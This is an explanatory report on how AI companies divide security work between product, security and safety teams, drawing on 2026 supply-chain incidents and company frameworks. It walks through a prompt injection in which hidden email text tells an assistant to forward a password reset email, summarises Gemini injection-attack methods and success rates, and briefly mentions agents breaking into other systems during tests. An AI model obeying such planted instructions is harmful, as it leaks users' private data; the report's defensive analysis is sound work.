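# Joining AI product development and AI security teams

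## What product teams and AI security teams do, and what joining them can mean

AI companies train models, programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, and sell access to them as chatbots, coding assistants or services that other firms build into their own software. Product teams build these products, and a separate security team usually protects them, along with anything else the company owns that a thief or spy might want. Some people in the industry want to bring the two kinds of work together so that engineers deal with weaknesses while a product is still being built. Others want to keep them apart, because people may check a product less strictly if the manager who wants it launched also sets their pay. "Joining" can refer to several quite different changes, so the argument is hard to follow, or to settle for a particular company, until it is clear which change is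 meant and which team does what.

### The teams inside an AI company

A research team trains and evaluates models. It hands over the weights, a very large file of numbers that determine how the model responds to input. A product team turns the model into something people can use. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a new team for the server side of its Claude.ai application, it wanted someone who would work with product managers, researchers and infrastructure staff to turn new model abilities into products.

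Infrastructure teams run the chips that models train on, the servers that handle customer requests, and the tools that engineers use to write and release code. One of these teams, Developer Productivity, builds and maintains the systems that handle all the code Anthropic staff write. An intruder in those systems could reach both research and product work.

The security team's main job is AI security, the company's general information security (laptops, email, office networks), or both. The chief information security officer (CISO) leads it. Much of the team's work consists of permissions, reviews and alarms, which are less visible than a model or an app. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated guide for job candidates, illustrates the range of this work, but it calls for some caution because it is hosted outside the company's own domain. According to the guide, application security staff review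 designs before products ship and run a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. An identity group builds the systems that control which people and AI agents can access the weights, customer data and training data.

Safety teams study and limit the harm that models do or make possible. They test how a model behaves, train it to refuse some requests, and build filters that catch others. At Anthropic, safeguards staff work with product teams before a launch so that customers get a new product with tested protections.

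These teams are less separate than an organisation chart suggests. Anthropic tells applicants on its recruiting page *Shape how AI meets the world* that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. But it recruits AI safety fellows and AI security fellows under separate titles on another recruiting page, *Join our team*.

### What AI security protects

AI security means protecting AI models, the systems companies build on them and their underlying infrastructure against theft, tampering and misuse of access. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines it similarly, as a system's ability to remain "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". The paper borrows the traditional goals of computer security: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read protected information), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability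 (they cannot block access to it).

AI companies have an asset that ordinary software firms lack, which is their models' weights. Weights are expensive to produce but fit in a file, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without any of the company's restrictions. An attacker can also make a copy without breaking in, by asking the product many questions and training a model on its answers. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 notice about a coordinated campaign of this sort, which the company says it disrupted.

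Training data needs protection from people who want to change it and from people who want to learn what is in it. In *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers*, Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2022) reviewed 860 papers and catalogued 102 attack techniques. Attackers who "poison" the data can alter existing examples, attach wrong labels, add their own examples, or change only the order in which the model sees them. Other attackers use the finished model to try to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, or to reconstruct the records themselves.

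Then there are the training and test environments, the machines and accounts where researchers build models and try them out. Security staff have always had to keep intruders out of such places. With AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, they also have to keep the model in. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, the first layer of defence is to contain models in "sandboxes", sealed-off computing environments, while research is still under way. The advice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint publication of the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, is to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weak spots. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' name for advanced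 AI.)

Product engineers connect the AI model to web pages, databases and outside services. In *FAFO*, an undated post, the security practitioner josephtlucas argues that these other parts of the product can reduce or magnify the model's risks. In one attack on such products, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the AI system that reads it follows them against its user's wishes. The attacker often wants customer data, meaning what people have typed, uploaded or let the product read.

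### AI safety and AI for cyber defence

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from what a model does or enables, whether or not anyone has attacked it. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice to an honest user is a safety problem, while the theft of a model's weights is a security problem even if the thief never runs them. The networking company Cisco says in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define "AI safety" and "AI security" inconsistently.

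Lin and colleagues propose distinguishing safety from security by intent, so that safety covers accidents and security covers attacks. They compare two ways of protecting a message. With a checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, the receiver can detect whether noise has garbled it. But an attacker who rewrites the message can compute a matching checksum, so to guard against attackers the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. This partly explains why the two fields need different specialists, since a method that works well against accidents can be useless against attacks.

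If a customer with a valid account persuades a chatbot to bypass its filters and write malicious code, the case could fall under either security or safety. The test of intent assigns it to security because the customer meant harm. But the customer didn't steal anything or break into a system, and the damage comes from what the model enabled, which points to safety. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use under safety. A company that assigns work by these labels has to decide explicitly which team owns this case, or each may assume that the other does.

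NIST, NSA and CISA classify incidents involving agents differently. In what they call a control incident, the AI system is the source, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test, when nobody told it to, causes both. If it breaks in because of a prompt injection, the agencies class its actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

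AI for cyber defence is easier to separate from AI security. A hospital that sorts security alerts with a model is using the model as a tool to defend itself. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, calls protecting AI systems "Secure", using AI in defence "Defend", and building resilience against attackers who use AI "Thwart". The two fields overlap when an AI company defends itself with its own models. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that its teams and researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. This is AI for cyber defence, and it is also AI security because it protects an AI company's platforms.

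### Two jobs under the name "red team"

A red team is a group of people or AI agents who attack a company's own system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games to cybersecurity and then to AI companies. The term gained a second meaning along the way. In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break into a system, for example by stealing a password and moving from one machine to the next until it reaches something valuable. An AI red team may do this too, but it may also try to make the model produce racist text or instructions for a weapon just by chatting with it.

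The definition of AI red teaming in a 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), emphasises harmful content. Its examples of flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and the risk of misuse, but not theft of model weights. josephtlucas thinks that most AI red teams work on content safety rather than traditional information security, but this is one practitioner's impression, not based on a count. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work. The paper describes a field that includes hunting for cyber vulnerabilities, auditing for discrimination and moderating content, with increasingly blurred boundaries. The interviews cannot show how common each job is, because the study excluded people whose red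 teaming did not concern harm to users.

Some red teams look for both safety and security risks. Microsoft says in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that its team does. Anthropic has advertised for a red teamer on its Safeguards team who would borrow methods from traditional security but concentrate on safety and new forms of abuse. So when a company announces that a red team has tested its product, that may not mean anyone tried to break in.

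### How security moved into software development

Software firms argued over where security belongs long before they had AI products. In the older arrangement, developers wrote the program and security specialists reviewed it shortly before release. The specialists therefore found flaws in the basic design when changing it was most expensive, and the company had to choose between launching late and launching with a known weakness.

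Firms then moved the checks earlier, which engineers call "shifting left" because a project is usually drawn as a line running from left to right. Specialists reviewed designs before anyone had written much code, and automatic tools scanned the code as developers wrote it. Specialists were still mostly responsible for security until DevSecOps, a contraction of development, security and operations, under which developers share the responsibility. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) says that developers used to choose data structures and software libraries without considering security, but under DevSecOps they design for it from the start. A firm can do all this and still keep its final review.

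Security flaws found late can be even harder to fix in AI than in other software. Megas and colleagues point out that some vulnerabilities are inherent to a model or the data behind it, and Kalin and colleagues expect that a security patch may look a lot like a new model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* nevertheless criticises many AI companies for testing systems after building them, much like the old end-of-project review. Anthropic's *Team Pillars* guide describes a "shift left" strategy that would let every engineer act as a security champion, a term that usually means a product engineer who spends part of the week on security for the team. Fazelnia and colleagues similarly built their catalogue of attacks to help AI engineers become security workers themselves.

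### Three kinds of integration

Integration means joining product and security work through shared tasks, shared teams or a shared chain of command. A company chooses each of these separately.

Suppose a firm sells an assistant that reads customers' email. Eight product engineers build it under a head of product, and four security engineers work under the CISO. Before each new feature, a few people from both teams spend an afternoon listing the ways an attacker could abuse it. The teams share only this task, and everyone stays on their own team under their own manager.

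Suppose instead that one of the security engineers moves permanently into the product team, becoming an "embedded security engineer". She attends the team's planning meetings and sits with its engineers every day, but the CISO still sets her priorities and pay. If she does all the security work alone and her new colleagues work as they did before, the firm has a shared team without shared tasks or a shared chain of command.

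A firm can also leave both teams where they are and have the head of product and the CISO report to the same chief technology officer. This changes only the chain of command. The engineers may never meet, and the product team still finishes a feature and sends it to the security team, which reviews it alone. In every company, all reporting lines already meet at the chief executive, so the firm is choosing how far below the chief executive these two should meet. That choice affects independence, the ability to report a problem or block a launch without the consent of those who want to launch.

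In real arrangements, too, sharing a task is separate from sharing a chain of command. When Cathedral's researchers test OpenAI's systems alongside OpenAI's staff, the two groups share a task but work for different companies. The nearest public example of a shared chain of command concerns safety rather than security. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over the role. Such a change puts two groups under one manager without requiring them to work together day to day.

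Kalin and colleagues describe tasks and teams in the most detail. They start with cybersecurity's colours for builders (yellow), attackers (red) and defenders (blue), and add mixed teams. The orange team teaches builders about attacks, the purple team turns each attack into a defence, and the green team builds those defences into new models. One person can belong to several teams, and in a small organisation a single person could fill the orange role. Kalin and colleagues did not try out this proposal in a company, and they do not say who would manage these people.

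## Mapping who does which security work in AI companies

Before a company changes how its product and security teams work together, it needs to know who does each security task today. It can start with a table that lists, for each task, who does the work, who answers for the result, and whom those people have to consult. A fuller version of this table is called a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed). The table is more useful here than an organisation chart, which shows who manages whom, because one task can pass through people under three or four different managers.

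### Drawing up the map

Seven tasks make a workable list for a company that trains its own models.

- Protecting the weights: controlling which people and programs can read or copy the files.
- Securing training and test environments: keeping intruders out of the machines where researchers work, and keeping AI agents in.
- Securing the release pipeline, the chain of automatic steps that turns engineers' code into an app or package that customers install.
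- Hardening the product: designing it so that, for instance, a prompt injection in one email cannot make an assistant forward the whole inbox.
- Red teaming: attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses.
- Watching for abuse: spotting customers who use the product to do harm, and accounts that thieves have taken over.
- Responding to incidents: finding out what happened, stopping it and repairing the damage.

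The column for who is accountable usually causes the most argument. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides an AI system into five layers and assigns exactly one responsible party to each component. CoSAI's reason is that time spent working out whose fault a failure is delays the fix. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, lists the layers as business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. He notes that "shared" is not a valid final answer, and he compares the scheme to the one Amazon's cloud business set out for cloud security more than fifteen years ago.

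CoSAI had chains of companies in mind. For example, a hospital may buy a chatbot from a software firm, which rents the model from an AI developer and runs everything on a cloud provider's machines. In that case, naming the software firm can be enough to show who is responsible for a layer. But when one company trains the model, runs the platform and sells the app, it is responsible for at least three of the five layers. Naming the company doesn't tell its employees which of them should do the work, so the rule has to apply to teams and people within it.

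DevSecOps, under which developers share responsibility for security, was a reaction to firms where security was somebody else's job. A fair objection is that if the CISO alone answers for flaws in a product, its engineers may go back to treating them as the CISO's problem. The separate columns for doing a task and answering for it largely prevent this. Any number of people can do the task, and their managers can judge them on how well they do it, while one person answers for whether it got done.

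Take again the firm that sells an assistant for reading email, and suppose it also trains its own model and has small research, infrastructure and safety teams. Its map might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Security and infrastructure engineers | CISO | Head of research |
| Securing training and test environments | Infrastructure engineers | Head of infrastructure | Security engineers, researchers |
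| Securing the release pipeline | Product engineers, under rules from security engineers | CISO | Head of product |
| Hardening the product | Product engineers | Head of product | Security engineers |
| Red teaming | Security engineers and an outside firm | CISO | Product engineers, safety staff |
| Watching for abuse | Safety staff | Head of safety | Security engineers, lawyers |
| Responding to incidents | Whoever is on call in each team | CISO | Head of safety, lawyers |

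Some of these choices could go the other way. The head of product answers for hardening because she decides what the product engineers work on each week, and a CISO who answered for it would have to ask her for their time. But she also wants the product to launch, so the firm gives red teaming to the CISO. The release pipeline is the weakest assignment because the CISO answers for scripts that product engineers write and can change without asking. The organisation chart doesn't show this problem. Either the CISO needs the power to block such changes or the head of product should answer for the pipeline.

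When filling in the table, it is best to ask the people who do the work separately from their managers and compare the answers. If a security engineer and a product engineer each name the other as responsible for a task, the firm has found a gap. If both claim the task, they may be duplicating work, or each may be doing only the part they like. Each row should also describe a finished result, such as "no leaked password still works", because "handle leaked passwords" lets someone stop halfway.

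An extra column for evidence also helps. CoSAI's framework has an appendix on evidence for each layer, with a separate part for AI agents and sample requirements for vendors. Inside a company, the evidence can be simple, such as the date somebody last checked that an ex-employee's access to the weights had ended.

### OpenAI's public documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new AI laws in California and the European Union. On publishing it on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework also deals mainly with severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Much everyday product security is therefore outside its main subject, although one chapter covers protecting model weights,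 training data and customer data.

That chapter lists many security measures but does not name a team or executive responsible for any of them. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, logs access to them, and lists approval by several people among its access controls. It screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity inside the company, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. Red teams, penetration testers (specialists who try to break into a system with its owner's permission) and outside auditors check that the controls work. The list has no entry for the release pipeline. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so someone may still be responsible for the pipeline, but the omission is a little surprising in a document that came out about two months after the first of the attacks described below.

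OpenAI mostly names roles for changing the framework itself. Proposals can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the CISO, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and "executive leadership". The legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU.

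This list shows who has a say over OpenAI's rules, but not who does which security work. The CISO, who may propose changes to the framework, is probably also responsible for protecting the model weights, but the list doesn't establish that. It also names no head of product or head of research, unless "executive leadership" includes them.

OpenAI also states that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. Regulators need this information, but an engineer who finds a stolen password in the middle of the night needs to know which person to contact.

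OpenAI has separate incident plans for AI safety and cybersecurity. Under the safety plan, staff first decide whether an event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is, then notify the appropriate teams. Response teams look for the cause and contain the damage. Some events belong under both plans, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems during a test. The framework does not specify who chooses the plan in such cases. OpenAI may well have an internal rule for this, and any company with two plans needs one so that staff don't have to debate definitions in the first hour of an incident.

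### Anthropic's public documents

Anthropic published a long list of planned security controls in October 2024. The list is still on the page that tracks changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The plans were for "ASL-3", a stricter level of protection that the policy then required for more capable models. Anthropic described them as non-binding and said that many of the measures were already in place. The list is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic meant to divide the work in 2024, but weaker evidence of who does it now.

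It assigns a few tasks, unlike OpenAI's chapter. The Security team was to review infrastructure changes, and an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by executive leadership, was to oversee the security programs. An in-house security team would include specialists in incident response, secure design and insider threats, and outside firms would simulate sophisticated attacks.

Most of the other entries have no named owner, and several would need more than one team. Researchers, for example, were to get convenient tools that did not give them direct access to the weights. Someone has to build such a tool, someone has to decide what it may reach, and it has to be good enough that researchers don't try to bypass it. The entry for access to the weights called for a written justification, a physical security key and approval from another employee, who could come from research, infrastructure or security.

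Anthropic's job adverts and the *Team Pillars* guide fill in part of the "who does it" column with the identity group, the application security staff and Developer Productivity. In its account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic also names Safeguards, Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science teams. The term "red team" covers two different jobs, so a team with that name does not necessarily break into Anthropic's own systems.

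Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a plan that would involve nearly all of these teams. Anthropic wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (including AI systems), and training that departs from the published principles meant to shape its models. Security staff would naturally handle an intruder found through the logs, and alignment researchers would be better placed to judge a suspicious training run. An engineer acting strangely could concern both groups and the personnel department. Some alerts will go unread if each group reads only those it recognises.

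The same policy includes an industry-wide recommendation that is relevant to who should be responsible for monitoring insiders. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate much of AI research, a developer will probably need controls that stop even its chief executive from getting around its internal usage rules. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. A company that adopted it could hardly make the chief executive solely responsible for those controls.

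The table compares the two companies. "No named owner" means only that these public documents don't name one, and either company may have assigned an owner internally.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Encryption, approvals, logs; no named owner | Identity group builds the access systems |
| Securing training and test environments | Sandboxes with restricted connections; no named owner | Security team reviews infrastructure changes (2024 plan) |
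| Securing the release pipeline | No entry in the framework's list | Developer Productivity maintains the code systems; scans of incoming packages (2024 plan) have no named owner |
| Hardening the product | No named owner | Application security staff review designs |
| Red teaming | Internal and external testers; no named owner | In-house security team and outside firms (2024 plan) |
| Watching for abuse | Automatic filters, human reviewers, investigations; no named owner | Safeguards team works on protections against abuse |
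| Responding to incidents | Response teams and two plans; no named owner | Specialists within the in-house security team (2024 plan) |

Anthropic's column is fuller largely because its recruiting material describes individual teams, while OpenAI's framework is a legal document. The difference is not evidence that Anthropic divides the work more clearly. Neither column names the executive responsible for a task. Anthropic also has a legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

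The table leaves out Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, but this doesn't mean they publish less. Microsoft's AI red team looks for both safety and security weaknesses, so the table would list one team for work that another company might split between two.

Any such map also goes out of date. Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were small, but a company that revises its rules this often should date its map and assign someone to keep it current.

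### Who answers for AI in large firms generally

Public documents from AI developers leave the executive's name blank, but there are survey figures on executives in other kinds of firm. IANS, a cybersecurity research company, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, published theirs in October 2026. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports the main results by annual revenue:

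| | $10bn or more | $1bn to $10bn | Under $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has a head of AI security | 65% | 9% | 6% |
| CISO is primarily accountable for AI governance | 7% | 11% | 26% |

The 65% of the largest firms that have a head of AI security comprises 18% where this is a dedicated position and 47% where someone combines it with another leadership role. Nearly three-quarters of these heads therefore have a second job. That can work well if the other job is running the security team, since one person is then responsible for the whole set of tasks, but it works less well if the two jobs require conflicting things from the same engineers.

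The table shows that the largest firms are the most likely to have a head of AI security and the least likely to make their CISO accountable for AI governance, possibly because small firms have few executives to choose from, while large ones can appoint a chief AI officer. Chief AI officers are the most common choice in the largest firms, but they are accountable for AI governance in only 22% of them. In each of the three groups, between 14% and 19% of firms have no single accountable executive, and between 43% and 48% have no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

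AI governance is broader than AI security, so these last figures don't measure how many firms leave their AI unprotected. Governance includes deciding which AI tools employees may use and for what, whether a use is legal, and whether it treats people fairly. A bank whose lending model discriminates against some applicants has a governance problem even if no one ever attacks the model. A firm may have good reasons to put a lawyer or a chief AI officer in charge of governance and make the CISO responsible only for security.

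Another IANS survey, reported in *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, found that 66% of CISOs have a dedicated AI policy, but 71% have not tested their AI systems at all. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 37% have a policy but have done no testing. Their companies could fill in the governance part of the map and still have nobody to list for red teaming.

It is doubtful how much these findings apply to AI developers, because the surveys cover organisations in general, most of which presumably buy AI or build on other companies' models. A retailer using another company's chatbot has customer data to protect, but no model weights or training runs. Coker gives no sample size, and the result for the largest firms could rest on fairly few answers. The previous year's edition, IANS (2025), drew on 1,500 CISOs and security professionals, but it is unclear from that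 total how many worked at firms with $10 billion in revenue. The figures show that large firms are creating the post, but not whether firms with a head of AI security suffer fewer attacks or fix weaknesses faster.

### Work that falls between teams

The release pipeline is a good place to look for tasks that no team clearly owns. Product engineers use it every day, infrastructure engineers often run it, and security engineers write rules for it. It also brings in code from outside the company, because modern software relies on thousands of free packages that other people maintain. An attacker who slips malicious code into one popular package can reach every company whose systems download it, as happened to several AI companies in 2026.

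On 31 March, attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used package, and an automatic job at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job was part of the process for signing the company's Mac apps, including the ChatGPT desktop app, and had access to the signing certificate. Macs use the signature to check that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the certificate could have passed off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but it replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

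OpenAI traced the incident to a misconfigured job. The job referred to a component by a "floating tag", a label that can later point to different code, instead of a fixed identifier for one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, a setting that makes a system wait before it accepts a new release. Each fault takes a line or two to correct, but it is hard to know who is responsible for doing so. An engineer who writes a job to release a Mac app may never have heard of the setting, and a security engineer who knows it well may never have seen the job.

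A second attack came about six weeks later, through another package called TanStack. OpenAI had begun rolling out such protections in phases, including the minimum age, but according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), two employees' devices did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the download. The malware used those devices to reach some of OpenAI's internal code and stole a limited number of credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to systems. The affected code stores also held signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace certificates again and ask Mac users for another update by 12 June. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or altered its software.

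Choosing a protection and installing it on every machine are separate tasks, and different people often do them. If the map puts both in one row, the security team can truthfully report that it has chosen the right protection while some engineers are still working without it.

The same attack hit the French AI company Mistral. Mistral (2026) found that an affected developer's device was involved, and that an automated worm had led to malicious versions of the packages customers use to connect to its models. One set did not work because it referred to a file that didn't exist. The other ran on Linux machines and collected credentials. Mistral reported no impact on its own global infrastructure. A team responsible only for infrastructure could have called that a success, even though customers who had installed the malicious package had to replace every password and key on the affected machines.

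The clearest example of a half-finished task comes from LiteLLM, whose open-source tool lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Martin (2026) reports that in May the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the internal tool and take an access token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code on GitHub (Martin, 2026). LiteLLM (2026) says that on 21 October its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. The cloud security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of that version.

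LiteLLM had tightened its security after an earlier incident in March, and its director of security was among those who signed the October reports. Recent security improvements and a senior security person were therefore not enough. The key also opened a tool for running AI agents. Companies have recently set up many such tools, often to help their own engineers, and an agent that can edit code needs much the same access as a programmer. A map of security work made before a company started using agents may not include them.

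A release pipeline can fail without an attacker. On the same day as the Axios attack, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had released about 500,000 lines of its internal source code inside a version of its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. That description is reasonable if a breach means a break-in, but the release still exposed secret code, and protecting confidentiality is part of AI security. If a company classifies such cases as release mistakes, its security team may never examine the step that failed, even though an attacker who got into the pipeline could exploit the same missing check.

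None of these companies has said which team owned the faulty step, or that its teams were unsure who did. The idea that the work fell between teams is an inference from the kind of failure. In some of the cases a single team may have owned the whole task and simply made a mistake, or, like OpenAI in May, been partway through fixing it. A clearer map would not have helped much then. Still, the failures happened at points where one group usually depends on another, and these points suggest splitting the single row for the release pipeline into several:

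| Finished result | What happened in 2026 | Whose work probably meets here |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic job accepts a package that is too new | OpenAI's signing job ran the malicious Axios version | Security and product engineers |
| Every employee's device has the current protections | Two OpenAI devices did not | Security engineers and IT support |
| One infected device cannot lead to a public release | A Mistral developer's device was involved in one | Infrastructure and product engineers |
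| No exposed key still works | LiteLLM removed the file but left the key active | Whoever finds the leak and whoever controls the key |
| No release contains files that should stay private | Anthropic shipped internal source code | Product and security engineers |

The first row shows why the map also needs a column for consultation. Malicious releases often disappear quickly. LiteLLM's was on the main Python package site for about two hours and Mistral's for roughly three, so a rule that made machines wait a few days before installing a new release would have kept out both. But the same rule delays urgent repairs, which also arrive as new releases. Someone has to be able to grant an exception, and that person must consult the security engineers, who can judge whether the repair is genuine, and the product engineers, who know what will break without it.

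Stolen credentials cause a similar problem when monitoring for abuse. Within about four and a half hours of the malicious LiteLLM upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. A thief who asks ordinary questions on someone else's account looks like any other customer to a team that looks for harmful requests, and a team that looks for break-ins may see only a valid login. One team has to know what the other has noticed to catch the thief, so the row for abuse needs to list who reports a suspicious login and who then has the authority to shut the account.

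## Weighing the case for joining the teams

Naming someone in the "who answers for it" column does not give that person the means to do the work. The CISO may answer for red teaming, for example, and still have to ask the product team to repair whatever the red team finds. The case for joining product and security work starts from this kind of dependence and has four premises:

1. For many flaws in AI products, only the people who train the model or design the product can make the repair.
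2. Security staff who come in late find problems when changing the product is expensive.
3. Security staff know things that product and research staff do not, and the reverse.
4. AI products change too fast for a separate queue of security reviews.

The four premises do not establish that the company should join its teams. They could all be true of a company whose teams only need to share tasks, so a true premise can still be a poor reason for a particular proposed reorganisation.

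### Six fixes for one email

Suppose the firm from the earlier examples, which trains its own model, lets its email assistant read and send messages. A customer asks for a summary of her unread mail. The model responds with a function call, which is structured text that the firm's software treats as a request to fetch the messages. The software fetches them and adds their text to the model's input, after her request.

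One message, from a stranger, contains white text on a white background instructing the assistant to find the customer's latest password reset email and forward it to an outside address. Models do not perfectly separate the instructions they should follow from the material they should only read. If the assistant treats the hidden text as a request, it produces a second function call, and the software sends the email.

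The firm could interrupt this chain in at least six ways:

| Fix | Who controls it | Could the security team do it alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore instructions inside emails | Research team | No, but it can supply examples of attacks | New kinds of attack may still work |
| Add a warning to the text that the model receives with each request | Product engineers | No | It may block sharing that the customer wants |
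| Remove the send function while the assistant summarises | Product engineers | No | Some customers want a summary and a reply in one step |
| Ask the customer before sending | Product designers and engineers | No | People get used to clicking "yes" |
| Limit which servers the software can contact | Infrastructure engineers, under rules from security engineers | Often | The customer's mail service has to stay on the list |
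| Detect hidden instructions or odd sending | Security staff for alerts, product engineers for blocking | Alerts only | False alarms, and alerts that come too late |

Network limits come closest to a defense the security team could impose alone, but they would not stop this attack. The stolen message leaves through the customer's own mail service, which the assistant has to reach to work. The limits would stop a variant in which the hidden text tells the assistant to open the attacker's web address with the reset link included in the address. Security staff could also watch the sending logs without anyone's help and might notice that the assistant had forwarded a reset email to a stranger, but by then the attacker may have changed the password.

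The firm's four security engineers can therefore notice the theft, or block the launch if they have that power, but they cannot by themselves produce an assistant that is both useful and reasonably safe. A firm that rents its model is in an even weaker position, because the research team in the first row works for its supplier.

### Who can make the repair

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has measured almost exactly this attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built on thousands of artificial conversations that included a user's passport number, social security number or password reset code. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contained an attacker's instructions. The attack counted as a success only if the model made a working function call that sent the private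 data to the attacker.

An attacker cannot see a stranger's conversation, so the researchers looked for single texts that worked across many conversations and measured success on conversations they had held back. They generated the texts automatically in three ways. In TAP, a model kept rewriting its attacks, and the program favoured those that brought Gemini's output closest to the intended function call. In "actor-critic", one model wrote attacks and a second suggested improvements. "Beam search" added random characters to a plain request and kept any that made success more likely.

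Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to produce. (The public version of Gemini 2.0 had extra safeguards, which the tests left out.)

For Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that carried out the user's real request, and included these pairs in the model's training. The programs then generated new attacks against the new model. The table gives the share of conversations in which the best attack obtained the passport number.

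| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points across the six comparisons. Only people with access to the training process could have made that change. But TAP still worked in more than half of the email tests and in nearly all of the calendar tests. The training examples had covered the email function but not the calendar one.

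A much simpler fix did better in the calendar test. After the retrieved text, the researchers added a warning telling the model not to expose private information. With the warning, TAP succeeded in 10.8% of conversations against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the specially trained Gemini 2.5. This suggests that prompt injection is not purely a matter for model trainers. It also fits the first premise as stated, because product engineers usually write such warnings. But Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning would work less well against more complicated attacks, since their tests involved only one extra function call. The warning could also interfere with legitimate requests, such as when a customer wants the assistant to send her passport number to a travel agent.

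The researchers tried eight such defences on Gemini 2.0, but not narrower permissions or customer confirmation, so those rows of the email table have no comparable figures. The percentages are also for models from early 2025 and may be far off for current ones.

How the researchers worked matters as much here as their results. The same group designed attacks, built defences and connected its work to Gemini's training, but it left the general training method unchanged and had no special say in which version of the model Google released. The group shared this task with the people who train Gemini. All the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, but nothing in their account suggests that the task required everyone to have the same manager.

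Microsoft separates finding risks from fixing them more sharply. Its AI red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws on more than 80 of the team's operations up to October 2024. In one, the team got a model to produce illegal content by writing malicious instructions on top of an image, although the model usually refused the same request in plain text. The team attributed this to insufficient safety training, which a red team cannot supply. Other operations found ordinary software faults. The paper doesn't count how many flaws needed each kind of repair, so it provides no figure to support the "many" in the first premise.

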